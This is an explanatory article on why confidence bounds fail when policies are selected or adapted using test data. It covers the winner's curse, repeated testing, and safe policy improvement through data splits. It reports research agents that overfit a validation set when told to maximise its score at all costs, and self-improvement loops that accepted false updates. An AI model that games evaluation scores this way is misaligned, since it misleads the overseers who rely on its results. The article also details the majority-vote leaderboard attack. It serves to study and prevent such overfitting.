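# Testing a policy that keeps changing during training: why fixed-confidence bounds fail and how to keep them valid

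## What a confidence bound on a policy promises

A confidence bound on a policy is a number, computed from a finite test, that with a stated probability such as 95% does not exceed the policy's true performance. Engineers use such bounds to decide whether a system that learned its behaviour may go into service, or whether a new version may replace the current one. The standard bounds come from classical statistics, and their proofs assume a single policy chosen before anyone looks at the test data. Training rarely meets this assumption, because it produces many versions, and developers often test them on the same data and use the results to decide which version to keep and how to make the next one. The probability that the bound holds can then be well below the stated 95%.

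### Policies, episodes and performance

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. One complete attempt at a task is an episode: the system observes its situation, acts, receives a reward, and goes on until the task ends. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, condense each episode into a single number, the return:

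R = (Σ γ^(t−1) r_t − R₋) / (R₊ − R₋)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. R₋ and R₊ are lower and upper limits on the sum, so the return always falls between 0 and 1. In many tasks, the return is just 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The performance of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return over the population of episodes it could encounter. A tester never observes J(π) itself, only the average return on a finite sample of episodes called the evaluation set.

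The same vocabulary fits agents built on language models. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test the complete agent, so a new version may differ in its prompt, code, tools or model parameters. They define performance as the expected score on a task drawn at random from the underlying distribution. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) split the improvement loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that suggests changes and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The version in use is the incumbent, and the version that might replace it is the candidate.

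Suppose a policy must succeed in at least 90% of episodes. Its developers test it on 1,000 episodes and tolerate a wrong acceptance with probability δ = 0.05. Training produces 100 versions, and one of them succeeds in 912 of the 1,000 episodes. That score is above 90%, but a policy with a true success rate of 89.5% will sometimes score 912 too.

### The guarantee for a fixed policy

A lower confidence bound L(π) deals with this by subtracting a margin from the observed score. Its guarantee reads:

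for every policy π chosen before the data are seen, P( L(π) ≤ J(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the random draw of test episodes. J(π) is a fixed, unknown number, while L(π) changes from one sample to the next. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own evaluation set and tested the same policy at δ = 0.05, we would expect no more than about 50 of them to get a bound above the true value. The 95% therefore describes the testing procedure. Thomas and colleagues similarly note that calling a policy safe states a belief based on the observed data, not a property of the policy. δ is also not the share of accepted policies that are bad. If all 100 versions in the example fall short of 90%, every acceptance is a mistake, however small δ is.

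The simplest way to compute the margin rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent returns between 0 and 1, the probability that their average overshoots the true performance by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound:

L = mean − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 2.996. Dividing this by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.039, so a policy would need 939 successes for the bound to reach 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. Lowering δ has a much smaller effect because the margin depends on δ only through its logarithm. At δ = 0.005, the margin grows from 0.039 to only about 0.051.

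Hoeffding's bound requires only that the scores be independent and have a known range. If the scores run from 0 to b instead of 0 to 1, the margin is b times as wide, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh write in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). This matters little for ordinary returns but a lot for importance weighting, which reweights old episodes to estimate a new policy's performance.

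For pass/fail scores this generality is wasteful. The number of successes in n independent episodes follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes heads in n tosses of a biased coin, so a tester can calculate the error probability exactly. In the example, the chance that a policy with a true success rate of exactly 90% scores k or more is

P(K ≥ k) = Σ (from j = k to 1,000) C(1000, j) · 0.9^j · 0.1^(1000−j),

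where C(1000, j) counts the ways of placing j successes among 1,000 episodes. For k = 915 the sum is 0.0607, which is too much. For k = 916 it is 0.0485. The pass mark is therefore 916 successes, and since any policy below 90% has a still smaller chance of reaching it, no such policy passes a single test with probability above 0.0485. The version with 912 successes fails.

The corresponding lower bound is the smallest success rate under which a result at least as good as the observed one still has probability δ. Clopper and Pearson introduced it in 1934, and Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends its counterpart for error rates as the standard way to report test results. In his example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 items. The 90% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.50 with a Hoeffding-type formula and from 0.30 to 0.47 with the exact method.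 The difference matters most when success rates are close to 0 or 1, and developers usually want them close to 1. A policy that truly succeeds in 92% of episodes reaches the exact bound's 916 successes about 70% of the time, but Hoeffding's 939 less than 2% of the time.

Langford also warns against the common shortcut of taking the average plus or minus two standard errors. After a perfect score, the estimated standard error is zero, so the shortcut gives a bound of 100%, whereas the exact 95% lower bound for 1,000 successes in 1,000 episodes is 99.7%. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject normal approximations for the same reason in *CORE-RL*. Their procedure lets a buyer test a finished reinforcement-learning policy without access to its internals, using the Clopper–Pearson bound for pass/fail episodes and Hoeffding's bound for cumulative reward.

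Both calculations assume independent episodes. GS and colleagues reset the simulator each time, with a newly drawn starting state and fresh noise, so that nothing carries over from one episode to the next. A thousand episodes that replay the same ten starting positions would hold much less information than the formulas presume. The population must also stay the same between test and use, and the tester must fix n in advance. (Confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size at once, remove this last condition.)

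### The policy that the data selected

What a developer wants to say at the end of training is usually something else. Write π̂ for the policy that came out on top after the test results were in. The desired claim is

P( L(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

It does not follow from the fixed-policy guarantee, though it looks like that guarantee with π̂ in place of π. An extreme case shows why the guarantee can hold for every fixed policy without holding for π̂, even though π̂ is a policy.

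A bound that is right at least 95% of the time for each fixed policy can be wrong every time if we choose the policy after drawing the test tasks. For example, suppose that in a very large population of tasks, each possible set S of 1,000 tasks has a policy π_S that succeeds on the tasks in S and fails on all others. Each of these policies has a true success rate near zero. If we fix S before drawing 1,000 test tasks, π_S will almost certainly score close to zero and receive a correspondingly low bound, so the fixed-policy guarantee holds. If we instead draw the test tasks first and choose the policy whose S is exactly that sample, it scores 1,000 out of 1,000. Hoeffding's formula then gives a lower bound of 0.961, even though the policy's true success rate is still near zero. A prompt that contains the answers to the test questions is a real-world version of π_S.

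Less contrived cases fail in the same way, but to a lesser degree. Each policy has some unlucky samples on which its bound is too high. The guarantee limits the probability of those samples to δ for each policy separately, but it doesn't limit how little the unlucky samples of different policies overlap. With δ = 0.05, twenty policies could in principle have unlucky samples that never overlap and together cover every possible sample, so that every sample makes one policy's bound wrong. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring policy tends to select that one, because an inflated score is what makes its bound too high.

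The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers, that is, in whether "for every policy" stands outside or inside the probability:

fixed: for every π, P( L(π) ≤ J(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ

simultaneous: P( for every π, L(π) ≤ J(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The simultaneous statement implies the claim about π̂ because it covers every policy the data could select. It is a stronger statement and requires a wider margin. Langford proves both kinds of statement for classifiers. For the fixed kind, he describes a protocol between a learner and a verifier whose only requirement is that the learner commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples.

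A policy chosen using independent data can still meet that requirement. The proof of the hold-out bound in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) applies Hoeffding's inequality to an arbitrary fixed function, then substitutes the trained network for that function. The substitution is valid because the training set is independent of the held-out data, so the network can be treated as if it had been fixed in advance.

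The substitution fails once the test data have shaped the policy. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) shows where the proof breaks. If a model depends on all the test samples, its losses on those samples are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives the same caution about its own use of the formula when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate a classifier. In self-improving agents, the dependence can arise even if no one trains on the test tasks. Sun and colleagues point out that it is enough for the proposer to see earlier results on the evaluation set and for its next candidates to be tested on the same set.

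### One test or the whole run

Even with the selection problem set aside, 100 versions mean up to 100 tests, and each test is another chance to be wrong. The union bound says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For two events, P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B), because the sum counts twice the cases in which both happen. The events need not be independent. Thomas and colleagues apply the bound to a search over two policies, with the same data testing both. Each test errs with probability at most δ, so the search as a whole can err with probability as large as 2δ. For k tests the limit is kδ. With 100 tests at the pass mark of 916, the sum is 4.85, which is greater than 1 and so doesn't limit the probability of an error. It does limit the expected number of false acceptances. If all 100 versions fall short of 90%, the developers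 should expect to accept up to about five of them. The union bound requires each test's error rate to be valid on its own, so it can't correct a test whose candidate was fitted to the test data.

Two different promises follow. Under a per-test guarantee, each single test produces a false acceptance with probability at most δ. Under a run-level guarantee, the probability of even one false acceptance in the entire training run is at most δ, which statisticians call familywise error control. For a loop that compares each candidate with the incumbent, Sun and colleagues write the run-level version as

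P( J(π_t) > J(π_{t−1}) for every round t in which a candidate was accepted ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π_t is the policy in use after round t. *SGM* (2025), which describes a "statistical Gödel machine" for self-modifying systems, has the same target, the probability of any non-improving change across the run.

A buyer who tests one finished policy once doesn't need to choose between the two guarantees, because they are the same for a single test. A per-test guarantee is also enough for a team that trains 100 versions but releases only the last, provided the team tests that version on episodes not used for training or selection. Earlier mistakes may have left the team with a worse policy, but the final claim about that policy is still valid.

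When every accepted version goes into service, the probability that matters is the probability of any false acceptance. In automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, an application Thomas and colleagues mention, one bad policy among many good ones can do serious harm. The run-level guarantee is also the right one for a claim that every accepted change was an improvement. It is useful, too, when each candidate is compared with the incumbent rather than a fixed 90%, because a false acceptance then lowers the bar for each later candidate, and the loss, as Gao and colleagues observe, may persist through subsequent rounds.

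Developers who can easily detect and undo a bad version may not need run-level control. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) offers a per-candidate guarantee for agents that rewrite their own prompts, and states that it does not cover the whole run. ZayxShawn argues that a known, small error rate per candidate is already far better than the usual habit of keeping whatever scored higher. That comparison seems right, but the theorem assumes that a non-improving candidate has no better than even odds of winning on each test task where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing tasks across rounds as an empirical question. A candidate shaped by earlier results on those tasks may have better than even odds, in which case the stated error rate is too low even for a single test.

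Gao and colleagues offer an intermediate guarantee, which limits the expected proportion of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. This suits a team that can tolerate a few bad updates among many good ones, but it would not suit the propofol case, because a harmful policy can still go into use when the proportion is low.

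## How selection, repetition and adaptation raise the error rate

Three training practices raise the probability of a false acceptance above the stated δ. Developers pick the best of several candidates, test in many rounds, and use results from the same data that will test new candidates to build those candidates. Sun and colleagues call these practices within-round selection, repeated testing and adaptive dependence. The first two raise the error rate even if every round uses newly drawn episodes. Adaptive dependence arises only when developers reuse episodes, because new episodes cannot have influenced a candidate built before they were drawn.

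A tester can correct for repetition by running each test at a smaller δ, and for selection by counting the losing candidates as well as the winner. Neither correction is enough against adaptive dependence, because the number of tests does not measure how much the test data influenced the candidate. Adaptive dependence requires new episodes or limits on the feedback given to whoever proposes the next candidate.

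### Repeated testing

Suppose 20 policies all have a true success rate at the 90% bar, or a hair below it, and the developers test each one on its own 1,000 new episodes with an error probability of exactly 5%. The chance that all 20 tests reject is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is 64%. For k independent tests it is

1 − (1 − δ)^k,

which reaches 99.4% at k = 100.

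This is the worst case, because a test errs most often on policies whose true success rate is exactly at the required threshold. A policy with a true rate of 89% reaches the pass mark of 916 successes only about 0.4% of the time, but testing a hundred such policies still produces at least one false acceptance in roughly a third of runs.

The formula also assumes separate episodes for each policy. Developers more often score all versions on one evaluation set, which makes the results correlated. If the set has a larger share of easy tasks than the population, every version's score rises. Versions from the same training run also tend to fail on the same tasks. Two unrelated policies that each fail 10% of the time would fail together on 1% of tasks. If two versions with that same failure rate fail together on 5.5%, the correlation between their scores is 0.5. With that correlation between every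 pair, and normally distributed scores, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 34% for 20 tests and 56% for 100. If all 100 versions behaved identically, the tests would be equivalent to a single test, and the chance would be 5%.

Correlation between tests concentrates false acceptances in fewer runs without changing their expected number, which remains five for 100 tests at δ = 0.05. With a correlation of 0.5, a little under half of the runs have no false acceptances, and the rest have about nine on average. A team that has had a few clean runs may therefore underestimate how many false acceptances a bad run can have.

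### The winner's curse

Suppose the developers score 100 candidates on the same fresh set, pick the highest scorer and apply the pass mark only to that one. The chance of a false acceptance is the same as if they had tested all 100, because the highest scorer passes whenever any of the 100 would have passed.

The score of the chosen candidate is also too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions where an item has the same unknown value to every bidder, and the bidder with the most inflated estimate tends to win and pay too much. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace the term to Capen and colleagues in 1971 and list other names for it, including the "optimizer's curse" of Smith and Winkler (2006). They stress that an evaluation method can be unbiased for each policy and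 still overrate the one that an optimiser picks.

The proof takes two lines. Write each candidate's score as S_i = J_i + e_i, where J_i is its true performance and e_i is noise with mean zero. Let w be the candidate with the highest score. Then

E[S_w] ≥ max_i E[S_i] = max_i J_i ≥ E[J_w].

The left inequality holds because the highest score is never below any particular candidate's score, and the right one holds because no candidate's performance exceeds the maximum. Together they give E[e_w] ≥ 0, with strict inequality whenever noise can change the winner.

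The inflation depends on how close the candidates are in true performance. If all 100 are equally good and their noise is independent and roughly normal, the highest scorer lands about 2.5 standard errors above its true performance. At a true rate of 90% on 1,000 episodes, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The highest scorer then succeeds in around 924 episodes, which is 2.4 points above its true rate and exceeds the pass mark of 916.

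More candidates make this worse, but slowly. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and any λ > 0,

exp(λ E[max e_i]) ≤ E[exp(λ max e_i)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ e_i)] = k · exp(λ²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives E[max e_i] ≤ σ√(2 ln k). For averages of n scores between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a ceiling of √(ln k / (2n)). The argument doesn't require independent noise, so it also covers candidates that share their episodes, but the candidates must be fixed in advance. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 only doubles ln k, which raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.4.

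Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates*, simulated a case in which no policy had any effect and computed ordinary 95% intervals for the top-ranked ones. The intervals covered the true value less often than stated, and for the second-ranked policy coverage fell as the number of policies grew. With three policies, the second-ranked one did not have this problem because it was the median and its noise averaged about zero.

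### The majority-vote attack

A search that learns from its scores can do far more damage than one that merely picks a winner. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where participants submit a list of labels and see only a score. Suppose the evaluation set has n hidden yes/no labels. The attacker has no data and no model, and proceeds as follows:

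1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Look at the k scores.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
4. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The random lists and the final list all have a true accuracy of 50%, because the procedure provides no information about new items. But the final list does much better than chance on the evaluation set.

The reason is that each score leaks a little information about the hidden labels. A random list's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Among the lists in the upper half, the average excess is √(2/π) times that, or about 0.4/√n. Every kept list therefore has a slight lean towards the right answer on each item:

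P(a kept list is right on an item) ≈ 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

About m = k/2 lists remain. In a vote among m lists, the surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to m, while the random scatter in the vote count grows only in proportion to √m. The majority's advantage over chance is therefore √m times as large as a single list's, up to a constant, which works out at

bias ≈ 0.8 · √(k/2) · 0.4/√n ≈ 0.23 · √(k/n)

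as long as the result is small. Blum and Hardt prove that growth of this order, √(k/n), occurs with probability at least 2/3. Picking the single best list uses one score and throws the rest away, which is why its inflation grows only like √(ln k / n). For 1,000 labels, the normal approximation gives these expected scores:

| Lists submitted (k) | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
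|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this. With 1,000 random lists and one final list, a cautious tester might divide δ = 0.05 by 1,001, which widens Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points. The majority vote scores about 71%, so the corrected lower bound is about 64%, even though the list's true accuracy is 50%. The correction covers the random lists because they were chosen without using any scores. It doesn't cover the final list, which was built using the data, and that single adaptive step is enough to invalidate the bound.

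Rounding the scores doesn't help much either. The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, the competition platform that Blum and Hardt studied, rounded to 0.001 percentage points. They simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used for the public leaderboard. The attack strongly inflated the public score, but the same submission scored close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

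The attacker must be able to answer each test item separately, which a competition allows but an ordinary policy may not. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found a way to do this with language models. Their attacker submits random routers, which send each prompt to one of two models, and then builds a final router by majority vote. They ran the attack on snapshots of four benchmarks, with 2,048 submissions on one and 32,768 on each of the others. For each benchmark, they took the 90th percentile across trials of the gap between scores on the reused and held-out data. Averaged over the benchmarks, this figure was 4.1 percentage points even when the attacker saw a score only if it set a new overall record. It rose to 8.4 points when the attacker saw the task-by-task results of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all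 tasks.

In 95% of trials with this richer feedback, the final router ranked first on the reused data but not on the held-out data. Few developers would submit 32,768 random routers, but many teams do look at scores by task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness.

### The limit that Hardt and Ullman proved

The attack uses plain averages as scores, but *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that cleverer ways of reporting also have a limit. In its model, an analyst asks what fraction of the population has some yes/no property, such as what fraction of tasks a given policy solves. A mechanism that holds n random samples must answer to within a small constant error. Plain sample averages suffice for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with n, provided the analyst fixes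 all the questions in advance. If each question may depend on earlier answers, no computationally efficient mechanism can stay accurate on n^(3+o(1)) questions, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions).

The exponent comes from the proof, in which an adversarial analyst asks about n² questions to identify one data point in the mechanism's sample, then excludes it and repeats. After almost n rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole sample and can easily find a question on which the mechanism is badly wrong. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) followed with a nearly optimal version of the result, which Blum and Hardt give as n^(2+o(1)) questions. It is nearly optimal because an efficient method by Dwork and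 colleagues can already answer about n² questions.

The theorem shows that a worst-case analyst can get wrong answers from any efficient mechanism if the population is so varied that n samples cannot come close to covering it. This rules out a general-purpose scoring service that answers unlimited adaptive questions about one evaluation set and is always right, but it does not imply that a training run of 100 rounds will go wrong. Any procedure that permits long reuse must limit something, such as the number of questions, the detail of the answers or the freedom of the search.

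### Why a loose bound can hide the problem

If a team simulates its training loop with Hoeffding's bound and finds no false acceptances, the reason may be that the bound is loose, not that repeated testing is harmless. In the running example, the exact probability that a policy with a true rate of 90% reaches Hoeffding's pass mark of 939 is about 8 in a million, thousands of times smaller than the nominal 5%. A hundred independent tests multiply that probability by nearly 100, but the result is still only 0.08%. The chance of a false acceptance would reach 5% only after about 6,700 tests.

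Most of this slack disappears when success rates are near one half, where pass/fail scores vary most. When the bar and the true rate are both 50%, the Hoeffding test errs about 0.7% of the time, and 100 independent tests have about a 53% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. A simulation at 90% is therefore a poor guide to how the same loop would perform on a harder benchmark. The slack also doesn't protect against a search that exploits its scores. In the majority-vote example with 1,000 lists, the plain Hoeffding bound is more than 17 percentage points above the true accuracy.

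### How much overfitting benchmark reuse has shown

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, but early studies mostly did not find the badly inflated scores that the theory predicts. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes these drops largely to a shift in the data, with model rankings preserved. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 100 Kaggle competitions and, as Allouah and Duchi report, found little sign of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier found the same in one competition with 1,785 valid submissions, where the leading entries did slightly worse on the public data than on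 the private data.

There are several possible explanations. Models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so there are effectively fewer distinct candidates than submissions. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best also learn less about the test set than the attacker does. Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, uses this idea. Allouah and Duchi doubt that this second explanation applies to benchmarks with many separate scores, because a submission can then set a record in many different ways. Preserved rankings help someone choose the best available model, but they are weaker evidence for a lower confidence bound, which is a claim about the score itself.

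Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect by training 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings of the training parameters, such as the learning rate, and picked the setting with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. Choosing on the test set gave a significantly higher test score on every benchmark, but both rules often picked the same setting (in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 12% on a paraphrase-detection task). In their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark.

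They take this as a reason to worry less about tuning on the test set. That seems fair for comparing models that all had the same treatment, but it is not fair for a confidence bound. If selection shifts a normally distributed score upwards by only half a standard error, a nominal 5% error rate becomes about 13%. The 30 settings were also drawn at random, without using earlier scores, so the experiment measures the effect of selection but not of adaptive dependence.

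Selecting the top scorer among language models inflates its score by a similar amount. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation using results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models again and measured how far each new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller sample, they estimated that the score of the two tied leaders was inflated by 0.9 percentage points. Correcting for this lowers it from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

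If all 173 models had been equally good and their noise independent, the expected inflation would have been nearly 5 points. The actual inflation is lower because most models are well behind the leaders and because models tend to solve the same tasks. Xu and colleagues' method preserves these correlations, but it treats the pool of models as fixed, so it cannot detect whether the models were adapted to the benchmark.

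Prompt search gives figures of the same order. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On the questions used to select it, the winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. The reference is a weighted average over the whole shortlist of prompts, and it is close to the plain average because two prompts whose scores differ by five points get weights that differ by only about 5%. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the winning prompt really is better than the others on the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues also warn that differences between reporting rules contribute to the gap.

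One of their baselines picks the winner on half of the questions, scores it on the other half and averages the scores over ten random splits. The result is 0.7 to 0.9 points below the same-data score in all four combinations of subject and search method. This gap is probably closer to the true size of the winner's curse there, although a winner chosen on half the data may also be slightly worse. The prompts came from a separate pool of questions, so adaptive dependence again does not contribute to the gap.

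Agents that revise themselves based on their scores do overfit, but not uniformly. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tunes agents on one group of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and then introduces a second group. GEPA, which evolves an agent's prompts, produced strong gains on the first group but transferred weakly or negatively to the second. That pattern fits overfitting, but it could also arise if the two groups contain different kinds of task. In Sun and colleagues' self-improvement loops, up to 20.7% of accepted updates were false.

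Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, saw both outcomes with the same research agents. The agents, built on Claude, trained models on eight datasets and repeatedly checked their scores on a validation set. To test whether the gains were real, the researchers had another agent compress the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens, a few words of technical shorthand. They gave this note and the training data to a fresh agent without access to the validation set. Under a neutral instruction, the fresh agent largely matched the original performance, so the gains could not have depended much on quirks of the validation data.

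The size of the validation sets also helped, because most had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. With 50 score queries, even the majority-vote attack would gain an advantage of only about 2 percentage points on 5,000 yes/no labels, but about 7 points on 500 labels, and agent benchmarks are often that small.

However, when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short note. Using its disappearance as a test identified the overfitted checkpoints with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

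## Keeping test data separate from training data

A confidence bound stays valid if the data used to test a policy played no part in choosing it. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the episodes into two groups, using one to search for a policy and the other to test it. Thomas and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning algorithm around such a split in 2015, and later methods have mostly kept its structure. Each split supports only one test, so problems arise when the candidate fails or when developers want to make a second improvement.

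### One candidate, one test

The algorithm takes a fixed set of recorded episodes, a minimum performance (the bar) and an error level δ. It then works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the episodes into a training set and four fifths into a test set.
2. Search for a policy using only the training set, and name a single candidate.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set at error level δ.
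4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the bar. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Because the candidate is independent of the test episodes, the probability of returning a policy below the required performance is at most δ. Thomas (2015) notes in his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that this holds whatever method generates the candidate. The search can compare millions of policies and badly overfit the training data without invalidating the bound, as long as it never uses the test set.

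Thomas could have tested several policies and corrected for their number, but every such correction weakens the individual tests. This may be unavoidable in a drug trial, where researchers must test several symptoms, but finding one good policy doesn't require testing more than one.

In the running example, developers with 1,000 episodes and 100 versions would use 200 episodes to pick a version and 800 to test it. Testing on 800 episodes instead of 1,000 raises the exact pass mark only from 91.6% (916 of 1,000) to 91.9% (735 of 800). With Hoeffding's bound, the margin grows from 3.9 to 4.3 percentage points, whereas testing all 100 versions on the full 1,000 episodes at δ/100 each would require a margin of 6.2 points. The split does more harm to the choice of version, because with 200 episodes each version's score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the developers may well pick the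 wrong one.

An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee and be useless. Thomas therefore also asks how often an algorithm returns a good policy. In the dissertation he drops the name "high confidence policy improvement" because it wrongly implied that an improvement was likely. An older algorithm, conservative policy iteration, is guaranteed to change the policy for the better with high probability if the current policy is far enough from optimal. But on a 4 × 4 gridworld, the simplest task that Thomas and colleagues tried, it needed more than the 1,400 episodes shown in their plots to make a single change.

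### Searching for a policy that will pass

A candidate that looks good on the training set can still fail because its estimate is too noisy. The recorded episodes came from other policies, so the algorithm has to reweight them, and the estimate gets noisier the more the candidate differs from the policies that collected the data. The search therefore tries to predict the result of the test. For each policy it computes the mean X̄ and standard deviation s of the reweighted returns in the training set, then inserts the number m of episodes in the test set. In the version based on Student's t-test, this gives

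predicted bound = X̄ − t · s/√m,

where t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large test set. If the predicted bound reaches the bar, the policy's score in the search is its estimated performance. If it falls short, the score is the predicted bound itself. In effect, the search picks the best-looking policy among those it expects to pass, or the one closest to passing if it expects none to.

These predictions are too optimistic when there is little data. If the search uses 10 of 50 episodes, it picks a policy that does well on those particular 10, which inflates X̄ (the winner's curse). The formula then uses the inflated X̄ to predict the result on the other 40 episodes, so the candidate seems certain to pass and then fails. This wastes a test but doesn't raise the probability of a false acceptance above δ, because the test doesn't use the inflated estimate.

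To reduce the overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

mixture = α · π + (1 − α) · π₀.

If α = 0.5 and the initial policy takes some action 40% of the time, every allowed mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm sets α by cross-validation within the training set. It divides the set into up to 20 parts, searches on all but one, scores the result on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. In Thomas's experiments, limiting the search to these mixtures helped most when data were scarce or the bound was very cautious, but could hinder the search when data were plentiful.

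### Three bounds and the data they need

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the bound. Their concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Reweighted returns are usually small but occasionally enormous, so it first cuts each return X_i down to at most a threshold c:

L = mean of min(X_i, c) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / m) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)),

where s² is the variance of the truncated returns. Truncation can only lower the mean, so L remains a valid lower bound. A low threshold discards much of the large returns, while a high one makes the last term bigger. The algorithm chooses c on one twentieth of the test data and computes the bound from the rest, which is a second, smaller split made for the same reason as the first.

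The t-test assumes that the average return is normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the observed returns with replacement 2,000 times and sets the bound from the spread of the resampled averages, correcting for bias and skew. Both usually give tighter bounds than the concentration inequality, but with a finite sample neither guarantees an error rate of at most δ. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on these methods "semi-safe".

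They tested the three methods on a skewed distribution that resembles reweighted returns, using samples of 20 to 2,000 and a stated error rate of 5%. In 100,000 trials, the concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate was around 5% at all sample sizes, although it was slightly above 5% in a larger version of the experiment in Thomas's dissertation.

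The main demonstration was Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With 50 episodes, no candidate passed the test based on the concentration inequality. With 900 episodes (180 for the search and 720 for the test), the same method produced improved policies. Thomas and colleagues report, without showing the results, that cross-validation reduced the number of episodes needed to 400. The bootstrap needed the least data, and with 5,000 episodes all three methods reached an optimal policy. These episode counts were low for the time. Thomas recalls that his first attempts, with Hoeffding's inequality and ordinary reweighting, took millions of episodes to get a decent bound on a problem with two states and two actions.

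### After a failed test

If the candidate fails and the developers search for a new one to test on the same test set, the harm depends on what information from the failed test they use in that search.

If the test reveals only that the previous candidate failed, the harm is limited. The developers could have used the training set to write an ordered list of policies in advance, moving to the next one after each failure. The test data then determine only how far down the list they get. Every policy on the list is independent of the test set, so the union bound applies, and the probability of a false acceptance in k attempts is at most kδ. For ten attempts at δ = 0.05, that limit is 50%.

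The list argument no longer holds once the developers look at the failed candidate's score, or at the episodes it got wrong, and adjust the next candidate. The next candidate then depends on the test data, which is called adaptive dependence, and counting the attempts no longer limits the error. In the extreme case, the developers use the test data directly to search for a policy. Thomas tried this by picking the policy with the highest lower bound on all the data and testing it on the same data, and found error rates far above the permitted level.

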